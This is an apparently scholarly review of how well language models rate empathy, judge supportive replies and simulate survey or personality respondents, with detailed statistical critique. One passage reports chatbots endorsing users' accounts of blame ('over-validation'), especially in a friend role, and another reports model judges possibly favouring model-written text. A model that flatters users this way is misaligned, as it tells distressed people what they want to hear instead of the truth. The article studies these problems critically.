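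Noisy ratings can still be good enough to train on. The researchers used 1,500 of the pairs to fine-tune BART, a much smaller language model, and its correlation with people's ratings of new pairs rose from .10 to .34. They then ran a criterion check, which most of this literature lacks. In it, 150 people wrote a personal story and read two others, one that the fine-tuned BART had picked as similar and one picked by SBERT, an off-the-shelf program that matches texts by meaning. Participants reported more empathy for the story BART had picked ($t(149) = 2.43$, $d = 0.26$).

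This d isn't comparable with those in the GPT-4o study either. Dividing 2.43 by the square root of 150 gives a paired d of 0.20, so the reported 0.26 must use a different denominator, presumably a pooled one. The reported $p < .01$ is one-sided, and the two-sided value is .016. A bigger worry is that the comparison changed both the program and the training. Participants also found BART's stories more original, so some of the extra empathy may have been a response to better stories. Even so, participants reported their own feelings about a story they read, which is better evidence than another correlation with two strangers' guesses.

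### Feeling empathy and predicting it

When GPT-4o answers 4 to "to what extent did you feel empathy?", the number can be read in at least two ways, as a report of something in the model or as a prediction of what a person would say. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*, AI can't feel another person's pain but can produce responses that people experience as empathic, which is forcing psychologists to be clearer about what they mean by empathy.

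Models' self-reports change easily, so they are weak evidence of a feeling. *Heartificial Intelligence* (2025) gave several language models standard psychological tests and found that they scored high on cognitive empathy but significantly lower than people on affective empathy. GPT-4o's ratings of affective empathy for the students' stories, however, were much higher than people's. If both results measured how much a model shares others' feelings, it would be strange for one to be below the human average and the other above it. But the tests, models and questions all differed, and any of these differences may explain the reversal. Fine-tuning on 80 stories also lowered GPT-4o's reported empathy by more than a third of a point on average. This training only showed the model which numbers people choose, so it is hard to believe that it made the model feel less.

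People's reports of empathy also vary with wording, mood and what seems the decent thing to say. Psychologists use them anyway because they correlate with other things, such as whether the person then helps. Someone who thinks a model might have feelings could argue that its reports should be treated the same way. But even if GPT-4o did feel something for the storyteller as a student whose class had turned on her, and reported it accurately, that would be one rating from a very unusual reader, and it would tell a psychologist little about how people respond to the story. Researchers who want to replace human raters can leave open whether the model feels empathy, because either way they need it to predict people's ratings.

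That suggests the prompt could ask for a prediction of what share of readers would choose each point on the scale, which is how GPT-5 came closest to the spread of people's moral judgments. The result may not carry over to empathy, but this wording would at least remove the ambiguity about who "you" is. A stronger model should also follow the scale better than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, and may well give ratings at the right level without fine-tuning. Its ratings still couldn't account for whether a reader once lost a job unless the prompt included that information.

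*Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested how well people and language models can infer a writer's emotions from text. In the study, 123 social media users labelled the emotions in 729 of their own posts, choosing from 27 emotions plus "neutral". Other people and five language models then labelled the same posts. Both groups agreed poorly with the writers, with kappas between 0 and .45 depending on the emotion. The models did somewhat better than the people. Their average F1 score (a measure that balances missed labels against false ones) was .40, compared with .32 for people of the same age group, gender and race as the writer and .28 for people who differed from the writer on at least two of these. Adding the writer's demographic details to the prompt helped the models only marginally.

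The models also tended to agree with one another more than the human annotators did, which could easily be mistaken for accuracy without the authors' own reports. Predicting a reader's empathy is harder than inferring an author's emotions from a post. The post contains clues about the author's emotions because the author wrote it, but the students' stories contain none about the person who later read them on Mechanical Turk.

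In *Labels Generated by Large Language Models Help Measure People's Empathy in Vitro*, Hasan, Yao and colleagues (2025) replaced some self-reported empathy scores with a language model's estimates of them. Participants had read a news article about someone or something coming to harm, rated six feelings such as tenderness and compassion, and written a short essay in response. *The Muddy Waters of Modeling Empathy in Language* (2025) notes that these scores are unusual in this field because they come from the writers themselves and not from an outside annotator. The model rated the six feelings from the essay alone. Where its score differed from the writer's by more than a set threshold, the researchers treated the writer's score as noise and used the model's instead.

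They replaced reports with the language model's scores only in the data used to train a smaller model, then tested that model on other people's unaltered reports. Its predictions correlated .648 with those reports, a record for this data set, and training with the replacements worked better than training with the original labels. So the language model's scores contain information about what people report feeling, and some of the discarded reports were probably careless clicking. But the improvement doesn't show that any particular writer's report was wrong. Judging from the essay alone, someone who felt a great deal but wrote three flat sentences looks the same as someone who clicked at random. Confusing the two may be harmless when training a predictor, but in a psychology study it would remove the people whose feelings don't show in their writing, making empathy look easier to read than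 it is.

Shen and colleagues divided the work differently, taking all the empathy scores from human readers and using GPT-4 only to rate features of the text, such as how vulnerable the narrator seemed, how vivid the emotions were, and how much happened in the plot. Two experts rated the same features for 50 stories. GPT-4's ratings correlated .80 with the experts' average for vulnerability and .59 for vivid emotions, but only .35 for how much thinking the narrator did, because GPT-4 tended to count remembering as thinking. The researchers dropped the features on which agreement was too low and used GPT-4 to rate the rest of the 874 stories.

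They combined the two and found that vivid emotions made readers more absorbed in a story, and that absorbed readers felt more empathy. The link between vivid emotions and empathy was also stronger among readers who were already more empathetic. GPT-4 could not have produced this last result by rating its own empathy, because the result is about differences between readers.

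## Judging whether a reply is empathic

Rating a reply to someone in distress should be easier for a model than predicting how much empathy a reader will feel. A rater can see in the text whether the reply asks a question, gives advice or changes the subject, so the reader's own history matters less. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, tested this on 200 text conversations, 50 from each of four data sets. In each conversation, one side describes a problem and a person responds. Each data set had its own scoring framework, a list of questions with a rating scale. The four frameworks had 21 questions, or components, in total.

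Three experts in communication answered every question. Crowdworkers had given 2,844 ratings of the same conversations, with one to eleven workers per conversation. Three models also rated everything, and the main results come from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its prompt contained a long guide to empathic communication and three example conversations with expert scores.

The researchers measured agreement using weighted kappa with squared penalties. They compared the experts with one another in pairs and compared the model and the crowd with the median of the three experts.

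| Component | Expert with expert | Model with experts | Crowd with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraging the person to say more | .62 to .73 | .86 | .43 |
| Exploring the person's feelings | .74 to .84 | .76 | .51 |
| Giving practical advice | .69 to .81 | .74 | .34 |
| Communicating an understanding of feelings | .26 to .62 | .59 | .37 |
| Fluency | .11 to .41 | .27 | .35 |
| Dismissing emotions | .35 to .51 | .17 | .12 |
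| Median of all 21 | .58 | .60 | .33 |
| Range over all 21 | .11 to .84 | .17 to .86 | .12 to .70 |

(The paper's discussion gives the crowd's median as .20, but its component-by-component figures give .33.)

Experts agreed most about things they could point to in the text, such as a question or a piece of advice. They agreed less about whether a reply communicated understanding, which requires guessing what the writer meant and how the other person took it. The model mostly did well where the experts agreed. Across the 21 components, its kappas correlated .67 with the experts' kappas, compared with .17 for the crowd's.

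The worrying exception is the component for dismissing emotions. The experts agreed moderately with one another about it, but the model, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet all hardly agreed with the experts. This failure doesn't show in the median of .60. With only 50 conversations, a few replies can change a kappa a lot, but anyone who wants a model to screen replies for harm would probably care about this component most.

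### Why compare the model with disagreeing experts?

Kumar and colleagues argue that empathy ratings have no single correct label, because careful experts give different answers. This complicates the usual test of a model judge, which treats the expert's label as correct and counts the model's errors. If two experts agree at only .28 on fluency, a model at .27 has not obviously failed, and the question probably needs rewriting. Matthew Groh, one of the researchers, told Kellogg Insight that model judges are "only as reliable as the framework is" (*Can AI Help Humans with Empathy?*, 2026).

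This is a sensible yardstick, but .60 against .58 doesn't mean that the model agrees with experts better than they agree with one another. The median of three experts is less noisy than one expert, so it is easier to agree with. Suppose each expert's ratings have reliability $R$, and all the experts use the scale in the same way. With squared penalties, kappa is then roughly twice the covariance of two sets of ratings divided by the sum of their variances. For a fourth expert and the average of the first three, that is

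$$\kappa \approx \frac{2R}{1 + R + (1-R)/3}.$$

With $R = .58$, the result is .67, or slightly less for a median. By this rough calculation, the model did a little worse than another expert would have, which fits the paper's description of the model as approaching expert reliability.

The experts' agreement may also be a low benchmark. All three had co-written the paper, and they worked from a brief overview of each framework, without the rounds of joint practice that are standard in communication research. Trained annotators using another framework for supportive messages have reached a Krippendorff's alpha of .73. The 21 components are also not separate tests. For eight of the nine questions in one framework, an expert's answer could almost be predicted from their other answers, so "validated", "affirmed" and "accepted" probably measured much the same thing.

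Ratings of the component "accepted" also show how a classification score can mislead. Raters judged, from 1 to 7, how far a reply would make the other person feel accepted. When Kumar and colleagues compared one expert's ratings with the crowd's, the F1 score was 16.4 out of 100 if only exact matches counted. They then recalculated F1 from the same ratings for every possible split of the scale into "low" and "high". It averaged 68.4 and ranged from 45 to 94.7. Weighted kappa between the crowd and the experts' median was .18.

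A score of 94.7 can be almost meaningless. Suppose an expert puts 45 of 50 replies above the cut and the crowd puts all 50 there. The crowd has 45 hits, five false alarms and no misses, so

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 45}{2 \times 45 + 5 + 0} = .947,$$

but it hasn't distinguished any reply from any other, and its kappa is 0. F1 also falls as a scale gets more points. The experts averaged 63.9 on a three-point framework and 32.0 on a seven-point one, even though by kappa they agreed better on the seven-point one (.60 against .46).

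### Expert, crowd or the person being comforted

Crowdworkers gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 components, and the models' ratings typically fell between the two. In one conversation, the supporter wrote "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts called this dismissive because it treats one person's trouble as something everyone has. One crowdworker agreed, but three others read it as validating emotions, encouraging the person to say more, and showing understanding.

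Kumar and colleagues suspect that crowdworkers give replies credit for good intentions. That may be a mistake by the standards of a communication course, but many people respond to a clumsy friend the same way. A psychologist who wants to know how ordinary readers would see a reply therefore shouldn't use a model that has learned to score like an expert, at least without correcting the overall level of its scores.

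For some questions, the natural target is the rating of the person who received the reply, not that of the experts or the crowd. One framework asks how far a reply "would make the discloser feel" understood, validated or cared for. Answering means predicting how a particular person would react, and in this data set that person had also rated the reply. On the six components with such ratings, the crowd's median kappa with the recipients was .33 and the experts' was .11. So the experts, whose judgment was the benchmark for the model, were poor at predicting how recipients felt about the replies.

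The crowd's advantage may be partly an artefact of how both groups used the scale. Recipients mostly chose 5, 6 or 7, perhaps out of politeness towards someone who had tried to help, and crowdworkers also rated generously. Weighted kappa is higher when two raters use the same part of the scale. An item-level correlation would show whether the crowd could also tell which replies had comforted people most. Kumar and colleagues didn't compare the model with recipients, so its agreement with experts isn't evidence that it can predict how a comforted person feels.

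Recipients aren't the right judges of everything either. They might well rate a reply highly even if it avoids a hard truth by telling them they did everything right. Groh warns against this kind of "over-validation" in Northwestern University's *What chatbots can teach humans about empathy*.

*What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem with much newer models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 answered 2,991 Reddit posts by people venting or asking for advice, once with no role, once as a close friend and once as a therapist. Two other models, Qwen3.8-Max and Claude Sonnet 5, scored how much each reply soothed the poster, offered another way of seeing the situation, or endorsed the poster's account of what happened and who was to blame. GPT-5.6 endorsed the poster's account more as a friend than with no role, and less as a therapist.

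In a separate test, 94 adults rated a sample of the replies. They found the friend and the therapist about equally helpful, with a difference of 0.10 points on a scale from 0 to 4. An equivalence test ruled out a difference of half a point or more, though that is a fairly wide margin. When two clinically trained raters both marked a kind of endorsement as present, the majority of lay raters noticed it in 18 of 30 cases (60%, with a wide interval of 42% to 75% because there were so few cases). Lay raters also agreed very poorly with one another about endorsement (intraclass correlation of .08).

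The two model judges agreed with the average of the trained raters at .63 and .65 on endorsement, while the trained raters agreed with each other at only .40. Chi and colleagues warn against concluding that the models were better than the trained raters, since an average is easier to agree with than a single rater. The .40 is also very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from .04 to .64. The study does support using a model to find endorsement when the researcher has defined it and trained people have checked a sample. A model that accurately reproduced lay ratings of helpfulness would not have shown the difference between the friend and the therapist.

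### Replacing the writer's report with a reading of the essay

The same question about whose judgment counts applies to the NewsEmp data sets, which contain the essays about distressing news that Hasan and colleagues used to train a small model. Before training, they replaced some of the writers' empathy scores with scores from a language model.

The original data come from *Modeling Empathy and Distress in Reaction to News Stories* (2018), in which Buechel and colleagues calculated each participant's empathy score by averaging six ratings of feelings such as tenderness. Participants gave these ratings after reading a news article and before writing 300 to 800 characters about it. The score therefore describes how the participant felt after reading, and the essay gives only partial evidence of that.

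Hasan and colleagues print two essays with surprising scores. One writer's heart "just breaks" for children killed in a war, but the writer's score was 1.0, the lowest possible. Llama 3 gave the essay 6.4 and GPT-4o gave it 6.08. Another writer summarised a mining disaster in a few flat sentences and had a score of 7.0, but the models gave that essay 1.83 and 1.67. The first score looks like the result of careless clicking, but the second may be an honest report of feelings that the writer left out of the summary.

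Replacing a writer's self-report with an outside rating changes what is measured from the empathy the writer felt to the empathy their text expresses, and the two can be very different. In *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2026), 968 people comforted a chatbot that played someone in trouble, and a model scored how empathically they had written. Participants' scores on two measures of general empathy explained at most 0.4% of the variance in the model's scores. Their own ratings of how they had done in each conversation explained at most 2.7%.

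The NewsEmp results also suggest that the writers' reports contain information the essays lack. In one set-up, replacing the writers' scores with the model's only where the two differed by more than 4 points raised the trained predictor's correlation with new writers' own reports from .536 to .589 (medians of five training runs). Replacing every score lowered the correlation from .536 to .483.

The record correlation of .648 is less impressive given that it was the best of five runs. The median was .548, compared with .528 without any replacements. The test set had only 83 essays, so the 95% confidence interval for .648 runs from about .50 to .76, which easily includes the previous record of .629.

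Hasan and colleagues offer two further reasons to trust the model's scores. One is that Llama 3 and GPT-4o agreed closely with each other (an alpha of .80) but not with the writers (.27 and .19). Noisy reports from the writers would produce that pattern, but so would accurate reports if both models had only the same text to go on and no access to what the writer felt.

The other reason is a blind check. Three of the paper's authors read 20 essays, each with the writer's score and the model's in random order, and chose the score that better matched the empathy in the essay. At least two of the three preferred the model's score for 18 essays, but all three did for only eight.

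Twenty essays is a very small sample, but how the researchers chose them matters more. They picked the essays with the largest disagreements, where careless answers are most likely, so the result is weak evidence about the other essays. The judges, like the model, were also assessing the text, so they could all be right about the essay and still be wrong about the writer. A better check would ask new participants to confirm or correct their own scores whenever those differ greatly from the model's.

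The replacements may also affect some groups more than others. Agreement between Llama 3 and the writers varied widely by race, age and income, and was slightly negative for Hispanic and Latino writers. Hasan and colleagues caution that noisy reports and uneven group sizes make these differences hard to interpret. But if the differences reflect how people write about their feelings, a fixed threshold would overwrite some groups' reports more often than others'.

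### When people choose between two replies

Choosing the better of two replies avoids some of these problems, because the choice doesn't depend on how generously someone uses a scale. In the coaching study by Kumar and colleagues, a model scored each conversation on six components, adding points for good listening and subtracting them for things like unsolicited advice. Then 150 people saw pairs of conversations and picked the more empathic one in each pair.

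When people chose between two conversations, they picked the one with the higher model score 51% of the time if the scores differed by one point, 73% if they differed by five, and 93% if they differed by ten. A ranking based on people's choices correlated .75 with the model's scores and .85 with a ranking based on the model's own choices between pairs. The conversations were drawn in equal numbers from every tenth of the model's ranking, and this wide range probably raised the correlations somewhat.

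Small differences matter because coaching raised the average score by about 2.9 points. According to the paper, an observer would prefer the conversation after coaching about two-thirds of the time. But its regression gives about 58%, based on a 51% preference at a one-point gap and a slope of 0.144 log-odds per point. Coaching improved people's replies as scored by the model, but ordinary readers would often not notice.

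*HEART* (2026) compared replies by people and by models in 300 emotional-support dialogues. Model judges agreed with human judges on 78.7% of choices, and human judges agreed with one another on 79.5%. A coin toss would agree about half the time, so both figures are less high than they look. On pairs where the human judges had no clear consensus, agreement between people and models fell to 61.3%. When they disagreed, the models were more likely to choose a warm reply that could have fitted almost any conversation. (Some of the authors work for Hippocratic AI, whose own model came second in the resulting ranking.)

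Agreement also depends on how researchers convert ratings into choices. In *MindTailor* (2026), experts rated supportive replies on five-point scales, while model judges declared a win, a loss or a tie. Exact agreement ranged from .49 to .69, depending on the judge and on which of two conversion methods the researchers used.

### Do model judges favour text written by models?

People in blind tests often find model-written replies more empathic than human ones, so a model judge is biased only if it prefers them more than people do. In *HEART*, human judges chose the model's reply in 46.8% of comparisons and the person's in 35.8%, with the rest tied, so the model won 57% of the comparisons that weren't ties. Model judges rated the model's reply better on every dimension in 53.3% of comparisons. That is a stricter criterion than choosing one reply over the other, so the two figures can't show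 whether the model judges were biased.

Evidence from other kinds of text suggests that some bias is likely. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues, 2026), a study of medical answers, found that model judges may favour model-written answers over human ones, partly because of their length and style. Wataoka and colleagues found that judges tend to prefer text that is more predictable to them. Since many models learn from similar text, a model could favour another model's writing as well as its own.

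*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) supports that explanation, reporting that models share a preference for model-written text but show no detectable extra preference for their own. Other results on own-model preference are mixed. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) found that models scored their own answers higher than reference judgments did, though larger models did so less. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared each judge's win rate for its own family's feedback with the average from the other judges. The judge's own rate was 3.8 percentage points higher for Gemma, 2.6 higher for Llama and 2.8 lower for Qwen.

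Researchers often choose a judge from a different company than the model that wrote the replies, as Chi and colleagues did, so that the judge can't favor its own writing. This doesn't remove a preference for model-written text that the two models may share.

Such a bias would do the most damage in a study that compares human supporters with chatbots. If a judge adds 0.3 points to every model-written reply, it shifts the difference between the groups by 0.3 points in the chatbots' favor. The kappa of .60 with experts doesn't rule this out, because people wrote all the replies in that test. Before using a model for such a comparison, a researcher would need human ratings of both kinds of reply, ideally matched for length, to check whether the model's errors are the same for each.

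## Simulated answers to attitude and personality questionnaires

When people rate a word or a reply to a friend in distress, a model can rate the same text. In attitude and personality questionnaires, however, people report their own views and traits, so a researcher who wants a model to answer an item such as "people get what they deserve" has to specify who is supposed to be answering.

### Turning survey participants into prompts

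The method comes from *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022). The researchers described each participant from American election surveys in a short first-person text, using details such as party, ideology, race, gender and age. The text ended with an unfinished sentence such as "In 2016, I voted for", and the researchers recorded how likely GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, was to continue with each candidate's name.

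They used real people's details because the people who write on the internet are not a cross-section of voters. If $B$ is a person's background and $V$ a vote, then

$$P(V) = \sum_B P(V \mid B)\,P(B).$$

Taking $P(B)$ from a representative survey corrects the mix of backgrounds, but not any errors in $P(V \mid B)$, the model's estimate of how people with a given background vote.

GPT-3 put the Republican share of the two-party vote at 39.1% in 2012, 43.2% in 2016 and 47.2% in 2020, compared with 40.4%, 47.7% and 41.2% in the survey participants' own reports. For 85% to 89% of participants, GPT-3 favoured the candidate they said they had voted for. Such high agreement is unsurprising, because the text given to the model usually stated the person's party, which by itself predicts most votes. Agreement was 97% for strong partisans and 53% to 62% for pure independents, for whom guessing at random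 would get about 50%. Argyle and colleagues point out that independents are hard to predict by any method, and say they expect the model to reproduce the patterns in a group, not a particular individual's answers.

### Eighty-five people and 252 configurations

Anyone building a silicon sample has to choose a model, its settings, the prompt format and how much to tell the model about each person. Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, tested how much these choices matter.

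The human data came from 85 people who had completed two short scales. One has six statements about whether the world is just, each answered from 1 to 6. The other asks people to rate their gut feelings towards African Americans and European Americans from 1 to 10, and the score is the difference between the two ratings. Cummins combined nine models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5-mini, with several levels of temperature or reasoning effort. The prompts varied in how much they included about the person (no demographics, only age and gender, or an extensive profile) and in whether they presented the questions all at once, scale by scale or item by item. Each of the 252 resulting configurations simulated all 85 people.

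| | Human data | Silicon samples |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with real people's scores, just world | – | −.24 to .40 |
| Correlation with real people's scores, gut feelings | – | −.29 to .22 |
| Wasserstein distance, just world | .05 between halves | .19 on average |
| Wasserstein distance, gut feelings | .03 between halves | .07 on average |
| Correlation between the two scales | .26 | −.40 to .78 |

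The first two rows show how well each configuration ranked the 85 people, and none did it well. The best correlation among the 233 usable configurations was .22. With 85 people, chance alone often produces correlations up to about .21 in either direction, so this result is no evidence that any configuration could rank people on gut feelings.

Low correlations here don't prove that the silicon samples were bad. Suppose demographics explain a share $R^2$ of the variance in people's scores. If a program gave each person the expected score for their demographics, its scores would correlate $R$ with the real ones. If a simulator instead drew each score at random from the true distribution for those demographics, the correlation would be only $R^2$, because the simulator's random variation is unrelated to the person's. With $R^2 = .10$, the two correlations are .32 and .10. The first program ranks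 people better, but its scores would have less than a third of the human standard deviation, so a researcher who picks the configuration that ranks people best may get scores that vary far too little.

The distances are fractions of each scale's full range. A distance of .19 on the just-world scale, which runs from 6 to 36, is 5.7 points. To judge whether 5.7 points is a lot, given that any two samples of people would also differ, Cummins split the 85 people at random into two halves, measured the distance between the halves and repeated this 2,000 times. The distance between halves was .05, with 95% of splits between .02 and .09.

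This split-half baseline is a lenient standard for the models, because halves of about 42 people differ by chance roughly $\sqrt{2}$ times as much as two samples of 85 would. Some configurations fell within the baseline, but the average difference was almost four times as large.

The last row matters most to a psychologist who wants to know whether the two attitudes are correlated. The correlation averaged .21 across all usable configurations, close to the human .26, but a researcher normally runs only one configuration. With 85 real people, any correlation beyond about .21 in either direction would be statistically significant. Researchers asking the same question could therefore have found a significant positive correlation, a significant negative one or none, all with defensible methods. The choice of configuration can thus create false findings even if nobody cheats.

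The closest estimate, .24, came from GPT-3.5 at a temperature of 1 with an extensive profile and one item per query. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 changed it to .00, and raising it to 1.5 changed it to −.18. Some of that difference may be chance, because each estimate comes from only 85 simulated people, but chance can't explain the full range. The correlations ran from −.40 to .78 even among the 31 usable configurations with a temperature of 0, where repeated answers hardly vary.

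### Why a good configuration was good at only one thing

A configuration that works well for one scale or purpose may not work well for another. In Cummins's data, how well a configuration matched the distribution of one scale was almost unrelated to how well it matched the distribution of the other (a correlation of .12 across configurations). Configurations that ranked people better on the just-world scale tended to be slightly worse at recovering the correlation between the scales.

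The demographic profiles may be part of the reason. Extensive profiles improved the ranking, but the seven configurations that came closest to the human correlation used no demographic details beyond age and gender. If a model bases both attitudes on the same few facts, such as a person's politics, it could rank people somewhat better while linking the attitudes in a way that people don't. Cummins didn't test this explanation.

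The human correlation of .26 is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from .05 to .45. Cummins therefore asked whether the silicon samples did any worse than a second small group of people. Over 1,000 random splits of the human sample, the correlations in the two halves differed by a median of .24. The silicon samples' correlations differed from the correlation in one human half by a median of .26, and the best configuration came closer to it than the other human half did in 89% of splits.

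The simulations look much better in this comparison than in the range from −.40 to .78. But the best configuration, GPT-5-nano with high reasoning effort, received no demographic information. Its 85 "people" were 85 answers to the same prompts, so the correlation can't have come from information about the participants. Doing about as well as 42 people is also a low standard for estimating a correlation.

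### Repeating the original demonstration

Cummins also went back to the third study by Argyle and colleagues, because results from two scales and 85 people might not be typical. In that study, GPT-3 saw a real person's answers to eleven survey questions and predicted the twelfth. The researchers measured how strongly each pair of questions was associated, both in the human data and with the predicted answers. They used Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). The average difference between the human and predicted values was only −0.026.

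A small average difference can hide large errors in both directions, so Cummins correlated the two sets of associations. The correlation was .72 for GPT-3's original answers. Cummins then tried 66 new configurations on 500 of the participants, and 53 produced usable data for every question (some models refused to guess a person's gender, age or race). Their correlations ranged from .23 to .84, with a median of .58. Without those three questions, all 66 configurations were usable, and the range was wider, from .01 to .86.

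The configuration that reached .84 used GPT-3.5 at a very high temperature, 1.5. In the first study, the same model and temperature with a full profile recovered the correlation between the scales much less well than average. The .84 is also based on fewer than 100 complete simulated respondents, since the highest correlation among configurations with at least 100 was .78.

Even this task was easier than producing most silicon samples, because only one answer at a time was simulated and the others were real. Newer models didn't do consistently better than older ones in Cummins's tests. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) compared two ways of producing silicon samples with the more recent GPT-5.4 and reported that both still diverged meaningfully from the human samples.

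### Does a simulated questionnaire hold together?

Psychologists rarely use a single questionnaire item on its own. They add up several and treat the total as a measure of, say, work engagement, which makes sense only if the items belong together. Factor analysis checks this by looking for a few underlying dimensions, called factors, that would account for the correlations among the items. Each item gets a loading on each factor, which shows how strongly the two are related. To compare a factor in human data with one in simulated data, researchers often use Tucker's congruence coefficient:

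$$\varphi = \frac{\sum_j \lambda_j^H \lambda_j^S}{\sqrt{\sum_j (\lambda_j^H)^2 \sum_j (\lambda_j^S)^2}},$$

where $\lambda_j^H$ and $\lambda_j^S$ are the human and simulated loadings of item $j$. By convention, .85 to .94 counts as fair similarity and .95 or more as equality.

These thresholds can mislead. Suppose three items have loadings of .8, .6 and .4 in people and .4, .6 and .8 in the simulation. The order is exactly reversed, but the coefficient is still $1.00/1.16 = .86$, because all the loadings are positive and the coefficient, unlike a correlation, doesn't subtract their averages.

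Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, dealt with this by shuffling the item labels 500 times and checking whether the match was better with the real labels than with the shuffled ones. Their human data came from 263 Lithuanian employees who answered 68 items about their work during the first Covid lockdown. Thirty-seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, received profiles of 100 of these employees, with details such as age, role, education and type of employer, and filled in the whole questionnaire for each one.

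| Questionnaire | Average congruence | Average after shuffling | Models better than chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work performance | .83 | .37 | 30 of 30 |
| Work engagement | .86 | .76 | 27 of 37 |
| Attitudes to change | .77 | .73 | 16 of 35 |
| Engagement with change | .80 | .71 | 20 of 35 |

The last column leaves out models for which the factor analysis failed. The models clearly reproduced the structure of the work-performance questionnaire. Work engagement has the highest congruence in the table, but most of that congruence would remain if the items were shuffled.

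Reliability was too high, whereas psychologists usually worry that it is too low. The standard measure for a questionnaire is Cronbach's alpha. If the items have equal variances, alpha follows the Spearman–Brown formula, with items in place of raters and the average correlation between items in place of one rater's reliability. With six items, an average correlation of .3 gives an alpha of .72, and one of .6 gives .90.

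In 79% of comparisons, the simulated answers had a higher alpha than the human ones, typically by .05. Two-thirds of the pairs of subscales were also too closely related to count as measuring different things, compared with one-third in the human answers. A researcher who piloted a new questionnaire on such a sample would overestimate how well its items fit together, and might keep items that human answers would have shown to be poor.

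### Links with other measures

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also tested a chain of relationships. In the human data, employees with better attitudes to change were more engaged, and engaged employees rated their own performance higher. This indirect effect was .16. It had the same sign in 36 of the 37 models, but the median was .42. A researcher who used that figure to choose a sample size would have recruited far too few people.

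The models also produced links that people didn't show. In seven other chains, the human indirect effect was not significant, but the pooled simulated answers gave a significant effect in four of them. Pooling exaggerates this, because the pooled sample had thousands of simulated respondents and the human sample had only 263 people. The median for single models was two of the seven, which is still more than false alarms alone should produce.

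The audit's most practical test fitted a regression to the simulated answers to predict job performance from attitudes and engagement, then applied it to real employees. A regression fitted to other real employees explained 28% of the variance ($R^2 = .28$). The average $R^2$ for the language models was −.14, which is worse than predicting average performance for everyone, but four models matched the human figure. Some of the failures may come from simulated answers that were too low or too high overall, which a few human answers could correct, but the audit doesn't separate these errors from errors in the relationships between variables.

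The best language model scored .81 on an overall measure that combined five kinds of similarity. The real answers of the same 100 people scored .89, and a Gaussian copula scored .82. A copula is a purely statistical model that reproduces how often people choose each answer and how the items correlate, and this one was fitted to answers from the other 163 employees. The comparison is a little unfair because the language models were not given any human answers. But anyone who already has answers from 163 people can use the copula, so the language model offers them no advantage on this measure.

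### Giving the model more than demographics

A digital twin is a simulated respondent built from many earlier answers by one real person. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, tested how much the extra information helps, using data from 2,058 Americans and a 44-item questionnaire on the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism).

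When the prompt included only a person's demographics, the four models' answers to an item correlated just .08 to .13 with people's answers. Adding the person's results on other psychological scales and on reasoning tasks raised the correlations to .37 to .48. The relevance of this information mattered more than its quantity. Prompts with demographics, the tasks and only those scales that correlate strongly with the Big Five did nearly as well. With the reasoning tasks alone, the correlations were .05 to .07.

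Zhang and Ma also report profile correlations, which compare a person's answers across items with the twin's. These were about .44 to .50 even when the twin was based on demographics alone. But they aren't evidence that a twin resembles the person it simulates, because a twin that always gave the average person's answers would also get a respectable profile correlation. Most people, for example, agree more with "is a reliable worker" than with an item about being careless.

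To compare average scores between people and twins, a psychologist needs measurement invariance, meaning the questionnaire works the same way in both groups. Zhang and Ma tested two levels of it, using networks of items instead of factors. Configural invariance requires the same items to cluster together in both groups. Metric invariance also requires each item to be equally important to its cluster in both groups. On the 44-item questionnaire, one model reproduced the five clusters with every kind of prompt, and the others did so less consistently. No comparison reached metric invariance, and more than half of the items differed significantly in importance.

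Results were better on a second questionnaire with 60 items, where fewer than half of the items differed. But that sample had only 702 people, and differences are harder to detect in a smaller sample. The human answers to that questionnaire didn't form five clean clusters either, so it isn't clear that the twins were really better there. If items carry different weights in two groups, the groups can have the same extraversion score for different reasons, and the difference between their averages has no clear meaning.

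Milano and Marocco (2026), in *Beyond Persona Prompting*, did away with the description altogether. They represented each person by five numbers, one per trait, and trained a small add-on that lets those numbers shift a language model's answers. The training data were 15,775 people's answers to 30 personality items. To build a silicon sample, they drew new sets of five numbers with the same averages and correlations as in people, and picked each answer at random according to the model's probabilities. These are the factor congruences for Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model:

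| | 20 items not used in training | A different questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| No information about traits | .28 | .23 |
| Traits described in the prompt | .46 to .50 | .61 to .63 |
| Trained on trait scores | .84 to .86 | .79 to .80 |
| Two halves of the human sample | .99 | .98 |

The average for the 20 items over repeated training runs was .85, and .87 with a larger Llama model. Training clearly worked better than prompting, but Milano and Marocco tried the prompts only on the small model, and written descriptions might work much better with a stronger model.

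The method is also somewhat circular. The five numbers came from people's answers to all 50 items, including the 20 test items, and the researchers built the human correlations between traits into the sample. They therefore looked at correlations they hadn't built in, such as the one between conscientiousness and grit (persistence towards long-term goals), which was .54 in the silicon sample and .56 among 4,029 real people. But simulated people with one desirable trait tended to have others too. The correlation between openness and grit was .37 in the silicon sample and .08 among the real people.

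That tendency also makes a common check too easy to pass. Across four outcomes, the silicon sample's correlations with the Big Five matched the published pattern at .87 on average. A made-up pattern that links every good outcome to high scores on four traits and low neuroticism, and every bad outcome to the reverse, reached .82. A check based on regressions that include all five traits is harder to pass this way. In these regressions, conscientiousness was the strongest predictor of grit in all ten trained versions of the model, and extraversion was the strongest predictor of leadership.

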